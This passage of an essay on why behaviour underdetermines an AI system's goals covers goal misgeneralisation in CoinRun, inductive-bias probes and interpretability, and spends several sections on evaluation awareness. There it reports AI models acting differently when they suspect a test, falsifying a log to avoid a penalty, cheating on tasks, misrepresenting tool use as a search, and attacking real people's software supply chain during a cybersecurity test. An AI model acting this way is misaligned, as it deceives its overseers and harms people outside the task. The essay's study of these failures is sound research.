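Goodman's own solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, the ones people have often used in successful predictions. This favours "green" over "grue", but it is less helpful with an opaque system, which may depend on features that people have no words for.

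Saul Kripke applied a similar puzzle to meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined "quus" as an operation that gives x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks how they know that by "plus" they used to mean addition. All their past sums fit both addition and quus, and if they had meant quus, the answer consistent with their past usage would be 5. The sceptic then argues that no fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind makes either answer right, a conclusion close to Quine's about translation. Kripke thought simplicity could not help here, because it can only choose between hypotheses about some fact, and the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which operation the person meant.

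We could reply that the person was always disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. With a calculator, we can check by typing in the sum. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we say they are adding badly, although their answers fit equally well with the hypothesis that they are computing some other function perfectly.

### Prior odds

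Under Bayes' rule, data can change the odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give the data different probabilities. If the probabilities are the same, any preference for the simpler hypothesis has to come from the prior odds, which are the odds before seeing the data.

Let H₁ be "A and B" and H₂ be "C and (A same as B)". Suppose an observer halves a rule's prior probability for each extra symbol, counting "and" and "same as" as one symbol each and ignoring brackets. H₁ has three symbols and H₂ has five, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of H₁. The past records agree with both rules, so they leave these odds unchanged. An observer who writes the rules in terms of C, E and G before counting symbols starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of H₂, and the records don't change those odds either.

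Now both observers submit 110, which H₁ predicts will be approved and H₂ predicts will be refused. If clerical errors again occur one time in twenty, an approval multiplies the odds in favour of H₁ by 19, to 76 to 1 for the first observer and 19 to 4 for the second. A second approval, with independent errors, raises them to 1,444 to 1 and about 90 to 1. The choice of language determines which hypothesis each observer favours until they can separate the two, after which it hardly matters.

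Counting symbols on the original form gives odds of 1 to 1 for "A and B" against "A and C". An observer might still start at 9 to 1 in favour of home ownership because lenders like to have a house as security. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowledge of lending rather than from counting symbols.

### Inferring what an agent wants

A man who eats cake every evening may want cake and act accordingly, or he may want to lose weight but have little self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether simplicity could help an observer decide between such explanations.

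They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. The person's behaviour is then

p(R) = π.

The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. We can test the grue hypothesis by waiting until 2100, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so further observation can't help.

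Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy π. Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action π takes and 0 to every other action. The greedy planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that returns, for each reward function R, the policy p would return for −R, so −p(R) = p(−R).

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the man |
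|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing and eats cake regardless |
| Greedy | R_π | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Opposite of greedy | −R_π | He wants to avoid everything he does, and always fails |
| −p | −R | He wants the opposite of what the pair (p, R) implies |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. Negating both parts of any pair that fits, as in the last row, gives another pair that fits, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If the man's behaviour fits the account that he wants to lose weight but has little self-control, it also fits the account that he wants to gain weight and plans in the opposite way. Someone who tried to help him using the wrong account could do a lot of harm.

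Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of an object. A program that contains any suitable pair can compute π by applying p to R, then build each degenerate pair from π with a few more instructions. So each degenerate pair is at most slightly more complex than the simplest suitable pair. The reversed pair in the last row adds only two minus signs to the pair it reverses.

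Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that any account we would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of each effect in each case. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes the same person judges it differently on different occasions.

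A critic can dispute the conjecture by arguing that the shortest way to write down π may be to specify a sensible planner and a sensible reward function, then apply the planner to the reward function. A degenerate pair would then need all of that plus the extra instructions, so the sensible pair would be the simplest. If the extra instructions took ten bits, and each bit halved the prior probability, the odds in favour of the sensible pair would be 1,024 to 1.

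But those ten bits depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for minimising and none for maximising might make the reversed pair shorter. An object's complexity differs by at most a constant between any two languages, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. Even a constant of ten bits would allow the prior odds between two hypotheses to differ by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their theorem is false in some languages, such as one that writes the reasonable pair as a single 0. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

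Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Since people often agree about each other's motives, they must already share some such assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity could be one.

Shared knowledge of how a system came about might also help us choose between hypotheses that fit. For example, people write loan software for lenders who want their money back. Human planning evolved with limited time and computing power, so some apparent biases may be shortcuts that worked well in our ancestors' environment. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult to work out in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The argument from evolution also has a logical gap, because natural selection depends on what an animal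 does. An animal with a reversed reward function and a reversed planner would behave the same way and leave just as many descendants. To exclude it, we would need to know what kinds of planner brains tend to develop.

### CoinRun

Researchers who train an artificial agent know its reward function and learning algorithm exactly, but they may not know which goal it has learned, as Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" fitted the rewards equally well.

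The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from cases where an agent in a new environment stops doing anything sensible. Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

"Go to the right" was only one of the hypotheses that fitted. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the agent's critic, a component that estimated future reward during training, gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no clear difference. The critic and the component that chose the agent's actions had learned different substitutes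 for the coin from the same rewards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins placed anywhere in a level.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measures how little the coin mattered to a standard agent. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, but a simple program that chose at random among rightward moves and jumps collected it in 55.50%, just by running into it. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

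They then tried an agent that kept both hypotheses. Given images from the new levels but no rewards, it proposed two reward functions that fitted its training. A person looked at a typical image for each and chose the one that showed the intended goal. After further training in the new levels on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin 71.70% of the time. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two functions collected it 65.42% of the time. The person's choice, a single bit of information, supplied the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

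Another remedy is to have the training process search for levels that separate the goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary training can fail when such levels are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of training levels separate the intended goal from a substitute. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score may produce that agent.

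In their alternative, an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary can keep moving it. They prove that an agent within 0.01 of the best result against a perfect adversary will also be within 0.01 of the best possible score on any new mixture of the same levels. In their experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but also sometimes failed. The proof assumes that the designers can generate the separating levels and give correct rewards in them.

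### Which features the system finds simple

The CoinRun agent evidently found "go to the right" easier to learn than "get the coin", though a person watching might think "get the coin" is the simpler goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The rules "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are equally short in English. To predict which rule a system will follow, we need to know its inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others from limited data.

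Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, devised a test called an inductive-bias probe. Suppose a system has been trained on loan decisions and we want to know whether it groups applicants by home ownership. We make up many small tasks whose answers depend only on home ownership, and train a separate copy of the system on a few examples from each. If the system groups applicants this way, each copy should give any two home-owners the same answer, even if neither was among its examples. Across many tasks, the copies should often give an owner and a non-owner different answers. The probe measures both tendencies, because a system that gave everyone the same answer would show the first but not the second.

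Vafa and colleagues applied this to planetary orbits, for which there are two historical hypotheses. Johannes Kepler could predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a gravitational force, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999).

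They then made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the quantities Newton's laws use (masses, relative positions and relative velocities) and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits where these quantities were very different, and different answers for orbits where they were very similar.

The network also did badly when the researchers trained it to predict the force itself. They summarised its predictions for five samples of solar systems using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that matches a set of numbers, and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. We shouldn't assume that the network was computing this formula, because symbolic regression favours short formulas and uses only a permitted list of operations. But when the researchers gave a comparison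 model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in every sample.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often produced wrong boards that still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to group positions by which moves were legal, which is enough for predicting the next move.

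### Objections to the probe

The main objection is that the probe changes the network it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They fitted only a linear readout, a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, to predict the force. On 50 new test sets, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a similar readout from the raw inputs. When the whole network was trained further, as in Vafa and colleagues' force test, the correlation was 0.05.

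Internò and colleagues traced part of the damage to the data used for further training, in which every star had the same mass. The network lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Retraining can also make a network look better than it was. In a supernova simulation, energy estimates read out from a network that had predicted the explosions poorly had an average error of 140%. Retraining the whole network cut the error to 18%.

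These results weaken the claim that the orbit network had learned nothing about force. As with other probes of internal activity, they don't show that it used information about force to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had chosen their method partly because several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same network, whether or not it uses them. Their probe measures what the network does when it has to learn something new. The result depends on the new data as well as the network, so a fair test needs data that vary in all the relevant ways. The researcher also has to name a candidate structure in advance, and a poor score doesn't show which other structure the network follows.

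Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the original network had failed to learn Newton's law. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more alike than any others. Even after training, a linear readout of position from these symbols had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

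They then varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how well linear readouts recovered the quantities in each theory.

| Past positions available | R² for the force (Newton) | R² for the shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly, and given a hundred, it did the same for the ellipse. The network given a hundred positions also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. So Newton's law was the worse choice for a network given the whole curve, even though most physicists would call it the simpler and deeper theory.

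Liu and colleagues also relied on linear readouts, so they have not shown that the network with two positions would pass the inductive-bias probe. Their results are closer to those of Internò and colleagues than they first appear, since a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83. One group treats a readout of roughly that quality as a sign that the network has learned the law, and the other as a sign that it has mostly learned something else.

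## When the system can tell that it is being tested

The tests described so far assume that a system treats a test input as it would treat the same input in ordinary use. Suppose the loan box also has a feature T, which is on when an application comes from an auditor and off when it comes from a real customer. The auditor submits all eight combinations of income, home and district, and every decision matches "A and B". But T doubles the number of possible inputs to sixteen, and the auditor has tried only the eight with T on. Each of the eight remaining inputs could get either decision, so 2⁸ = 256 rules fit the auditor's results. One of these rules ignores T, while another follows "A and B" for auditors and refuses every real customer.

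The auditor can't separate these rules by inventing another applicant, because anything the auditor submits is a test.

The system can't detect an audit directly, so it has to rely on proxies, such as a hundred applications arriving from one address. An auditor who knows about a proxy can remove it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. One of its cues was the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Researchers had earlier found much higher emissions by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

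### The bouncer problem

People who can't test a system freely may ask for reasons instead. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) uses a nightclub bouncer as an analogy for a company that explains its decisions online. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't say so, because such discrimination is illegal. He will give each person a reason they are likely to accept, such as the wrong shoes.

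Le Merrer and Trédan require an honest explanation to state a condition that always leads to the decision. If a lender says "we refused you because you don't own a home", it should refuse everyone who doesn't own a home. The applicant can check that she doesn't own a home and that her refusal fits the stated reason, but she can't tell from her own case whether the lender refuses everyone else who doesn't own one.

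A dishonest company can always pass both of her checks. It first makes the decision using whatever features it likes. It then finds a second rule that ignores the forbidden features but gives the same decision for this applicant, and explains that rule instead. Such a rule always exists because it has to match only one decision. The rule could even refuse this applicant's exact combination of permitted features and approve everyone else, although the explanation would then only single out the applicant.

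Suppose the law forbids lenders from considering whether an applicant lives in the district, but the box secretly follows "A and C". It refuses applicant 100, who has an income but no home and lives outside the district. The lender tells her that it lends only to home-owners with an income, and everything she can check is true. But the box approves applicant 101, who also has an income and no home but lives in the district, so the lender's stated rule must be false.

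The company can't avoid such conflicts entirely. If a forbidden feature affects its decisions, there must be two possible applicants who differ only in that feature and get different decisions. Any explanation that uses only permitted features and is true of one applicant is also true of the other, so applicants who fit the explanation don't all get the same decision.

If the lender hasn't changed its rule in the meantime, an inconsistency shows that at least one explanation was false. It shows that the district was the real reason only if the two applicants are otherwise the same. Finding no inconsistency is weak evidence of honesty, because conflicting pairs may be rare. Le Merrer and Trédan modelled a user who requests several explanations from a neural network trained on German credit records, and concluded that such a user would probably not catch the lie in practice.

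Anti-discrimination groups look for such pairs directly by sending people who differ only in, say, skin colour to a club. This works only if the bouncer takes them for ordinary customers. If he recognises them as testers, he can let them all in and go back to discriminating after they leave.

### What a perfect test record identifies

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a problem of identifiability for tests of whether AI systems behave as intended. A hypothesis θ specifies how a system behaves in every possible interaction. An evaluation regime E is a testing procedure in which the evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions. The system also receives a signal Z, which might be the layout of a prompt. Its policy

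π_θ(a | h, z)

gives the probability of action a after history h when the signal is z.

A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a signal Z that carries information about the evaluation E, meaning that their mutual information, I(Z; E), is greater than zero. Mutual information is zero only when knowing one variable doesn't help predict the other. The definition doesn't require the system to believe that it is being tested, so a model that does worse on anything laid out like an exam would count.

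The indistinguishability set of a hypothesis contains all the hypotheses that are observationally equivalent to it under the test.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions. The evaluator observes finitely many interactions, the hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal, and at least two hypotheses agree on all the interactions in the test but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within that regime can tell those two apart. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro writes the probability of an interaction as the probabilities of the evaluator's messages multiplied by those of the system's actions, averaged over the possible signals. Both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the actions, so they also give the same probability for every test result. A perfect record therefore shows only that the system complies during the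 test.

This follows almost immediately from the definitions, because the third assumption is that the two hypotheses agree everywhere the evaluator looks. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such hypotheses exist simply because testing is finite. The argument would also apply to a system that couldn't recognise a test, since some inputs would always remain untried. Test recognition makes the problem worse because more tests of the same kind don't help. The 256 rules for the loan box remain possible even though the auditor has tried every combination of income, home and district.

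Whether real models depend on such signals has to be tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that does, which shows that such models are possible but not that ordinary training produces them.

If a system behaves differently in tests, we still don't know why. Santos-Grueiro gives an invented example of agents that must reach a goal without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in real use do. One agent avoids the lava with or without the guardrails. Another steers by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third takes the guardrails as a sign of a test and follows a risky shortcut when they are missing. All three behave safely in the tests, and the last two may both fail in use, although only the third has a second objective.

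Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ. Let R be the regime, either test or real use, with equal probability. For any kind of action, the difference between its probability in tests and its probability in use is at most

√(2 I(Z; R)),

where Z now includes everything the system can observe.

We can get a similar limit without mutual information. Suppose someone who saw Z could guess whether an interaction is a test with probability at most q of being right. Someone who saw only the system's action could not do better, because the action depends on the regime only through Z, so the two probabilities can differ by at most 2q − 1. They must be equal if q is 0.5, but can differ by 10 percentage points if q is 0.55. That is still a lot for a harmful action, because a system that never took it in tests could take it in a tenth of real interactions.

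### How often models suspect a test

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so evaluators can search that reasoning for remarks about tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines new models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on this work by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Mythos is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse.

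Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. The figure is the share of conversations that scored 6 or more, which means that the evidence connected awareness of a test to a particular choice or action. The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these results from Anthropic's technical documentation. If a model wondered whether it was being tested and then dismissed the idea, that would count towards AISI's 96% but not necessarily towards Anthropic's 43%.

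Figures based on a model's written reasoning can also miss suspicions that the model doesn't write down. Forkast reported in July 2026 that the evaluation group Apollo Research had found remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model might suspect tests less often or only write down its suspicions less often.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI, describes the same ambiguity. In one test, a model had to record values that exceeded a required limit, and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Late in one stage of training, the model mentioned grading or oversight in its reasoning in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. By release, these figures had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had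 learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had only stopped writing about the grading.

### Whether the suspicion changes anything

A model can suspect that it is being tested and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. Anthropic's score requires the suspicion to be connected to some choice, but it doesn't show what the model would have chosen without the suspicion. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the suspicion's effect.

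An experimenter can measure the effect of suspecting a test by giving a model the same task with and without a cue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to some runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison may also understate the effect of suspicion if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line.

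Besides announcing a test, the line states that the benchmark measures behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) suggests that this detail may matter. The study, done at OpenAI, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

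Hsu and Arnesen also compared models' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how this could happen. A model might recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that following instructions earns the reward. So we can't assume that models always behave better when they suspect a test. But this comparison is less controlled than adding one line to a prompt, because tests and real use differ in other ways too.

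Other experiments had the opposite result. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness that it was being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it.

A model's stated belief about a test may not explain its behaviour. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if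 the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of the evaluation. A good result in the same kind of test fits both explanations.

### Tests that look like ordinary use

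Records of ordinary use supply some of the cases that an auditor can't create. The loan box's past records come from real customers, so they show its decisions for four of the eight inputs with T off, which reduces the 256 possible rules to 2⁴ = 16. One of the remaining rules applies "A and B" to auditors and "A and C" to everyone else. The records can't exclude it because no real customer has had a home without living in the district.

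Evaluators can also make tests look more like ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. They then had a new model write the next reply. After the model's release, they could compare these replies with its replies to real users.

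To find out how well a model could recognize a test, the researchers gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks about alignment tests, and about grading or oversight more generally. The table includes tests for scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals, and for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

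| Source of conversations | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning considered grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

On an equal mix of real conversations and scheming tests, this detector would be right about 97% of the time, so the limit of 2q − 1 allows behaviour to differ almost completely between the two. On an equal mix of real and simulated conversations, it would do no better than chance. A better detector might find differences that this one missed, so this result doesn't prove that behaviour is the same in both.

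The detector relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms on real conversations came largely from people asking for help with schoolwork or trying out what the model could do. These conversations also weaken the correlation between the signs of a test and actual testing, because they have those signs but come from ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues checked their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the types of forbidden content whose rates changed by at least half between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from prompts that had previously caused trouble were right in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming the rates had not changed since the previous model.

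The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which can affect behaviour even if the model never suspects a test.

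Agents that edit files and send requests are harder to test in this way, because an unreleased agent with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the agent's tool responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated versions of the same work and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids. A more capable agent might still notice something that the judge missed.

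## Whether looking inside settles the matter

An auditor who can open the loan box can get around the problem of test recognition. If the wire that carries T, the sign of an audit, isn't connected to anything, the decisions can't depend on it. If it is connected, the auditor can switch it off and submit all eight kinds of applicant again. The auditor can also find out things that testing inputs can't reveal, such as whether any wire is on for exactly one of income and home, or whether anything reads the memory cell that stores the district. Anderson thought physiological data of this kind might settle the dispute about mental images.

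The loan box is easy to interpret because an engineer designed it and can label the wires. The parts of a neural network have no such labels, so researchers can read every number inside one but have to work out what the numbers stand for.

### Neurons, circuits and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers who inspected language networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

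Most explanations involve a circuit of several connected neurons. Researchers test a proposed circuit with an intervention, in which they overwrite some activations while the network runs and see whether the output changes. They can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to the value it had for a different input. Copying a value from a chosen input is called patching.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network, each with its own standard of success. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then work out what each neuron in it computes. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for neurons whose activations behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps.

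Suppose a network must output 1 only for applicants who have an income (A) or a home (B) but not both, a function known as exclusive-or. The network has two neurons in its first layer, p and q, and two in its second, u and v.

| Applicant | p = 4A + B | q = A + 4B | u = p + q | v = p + q − 5, or 0 if negative | Output = (u − 2v)/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
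| Home only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

To interpret p as a yes/no feature, we have to choose a cutoff between low and high activations. With a cutoff between 1 and 4, p is high for applicants with an income. With a cutoff between 0 and 1, it is high for applicants with at least one of income and home, and with a cutoff between 4 and 5, only for applicants with both. Three interpretations of the whole circuit are consistent, meaning that what each neuron stands for follows from what its inputs stand for. In the first, p stands for income and q for home. In the second, p stands for "at least one" and q for "both", and in the third, p stands for "both" and q for "at least one". In all three, u stands for "at least one", v stands for "both", and the output is "u and not v".

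An intervention can distinguish these interpretations. For an applicant with neither income nor a home, we replace p's activation with 1, its value for someone who has only a home. The output becomes 0.2, which we count as 0 because it is below 0.5. If p stood for "at least one", the swap would have switched it on, and the output should have been 1. If p stands for income, the output should be 0, because neither applicant has an income. A similar swap on q rules out the reversed interpretation, while the interpretation as income and home correctly predicts the result of every such swap.

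Méloux and colleagues score candidate algorithms by intervention interchange accuracy, which measures how well the outputs of the algorithm and the network agree after such swaps. A perfect score means they agree after every swap. This standard is demanding enough that one might expect only one explanation to meet it.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive-or, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that it was small enough to enumerate every circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all, not counting trivial variations such as swapping 0 and 1.

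For the other strategy, they tried only two candidate algorithms. They found 159 ways, not counting redundant versions, to match an algorithm's steps to the network's activations with perfect interchange accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so interventions didn't show which one the network was using or which activations carried out its steps.

They then repeated the experiment with other logic functions and network sizes. As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers had time to check only circuits that left out a large part of the network.

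The number of explanations fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, at least up to four. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network with more to do has less spare capacity for each task. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, so these small networks may exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

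In these experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest parts, did not single out one explanation, and neither did choosing the simplest. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. As with simplicity in general, we would need a reason to think that training favours the smallest circuit.

However, running one of the 85 circuits alone shows only that it could do the job if the rest of the network were missing. In the intact network all the parts run together, so several of the 85 may be contributing at once. If an engineer put two copies of the same component in the loan box and either could produce the decision, each copy would count as a perfect circuit, but saying that the box uses one particular copy would describe it poorly.

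Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for explanations. One comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, not just a convenient subset. Anyone who leaves out a component must show that it makes no causal difference. Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing explanations against several criteria at once, as neuroscientists do. But they have not shown that any of these proposals would leave only one explanation.

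Another reply is that we may not need a unique explanation. An engineer who wants to predict or change what a network does can use any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues describe the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics as positing different entities but making identical predictions. This reply is close to the predictive view of content, applied to mechanisms. It is less helpful for finding out whether a network contains a particular state, because two equally useful explanations may imply different answers.

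### Circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for more than one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that performed the same function in open language models from the Pythia family with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The differences may not matter much here, since the circuits are in effect different descriptions of one mechanism.

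*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether circuit evidence holds up when the analysis is changed in ways a competent researcher could defend. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. This is worrying because the conclusion about what the circuit does would depend partly on who did the analysis.

### Whether single neurons have clear meanings

A network would have far fewer possible interpretations if each neuron had one clear meaning. Until recently, most researchers thought such neurons were rare. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder,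 to separate a network's activity into more readable parts.

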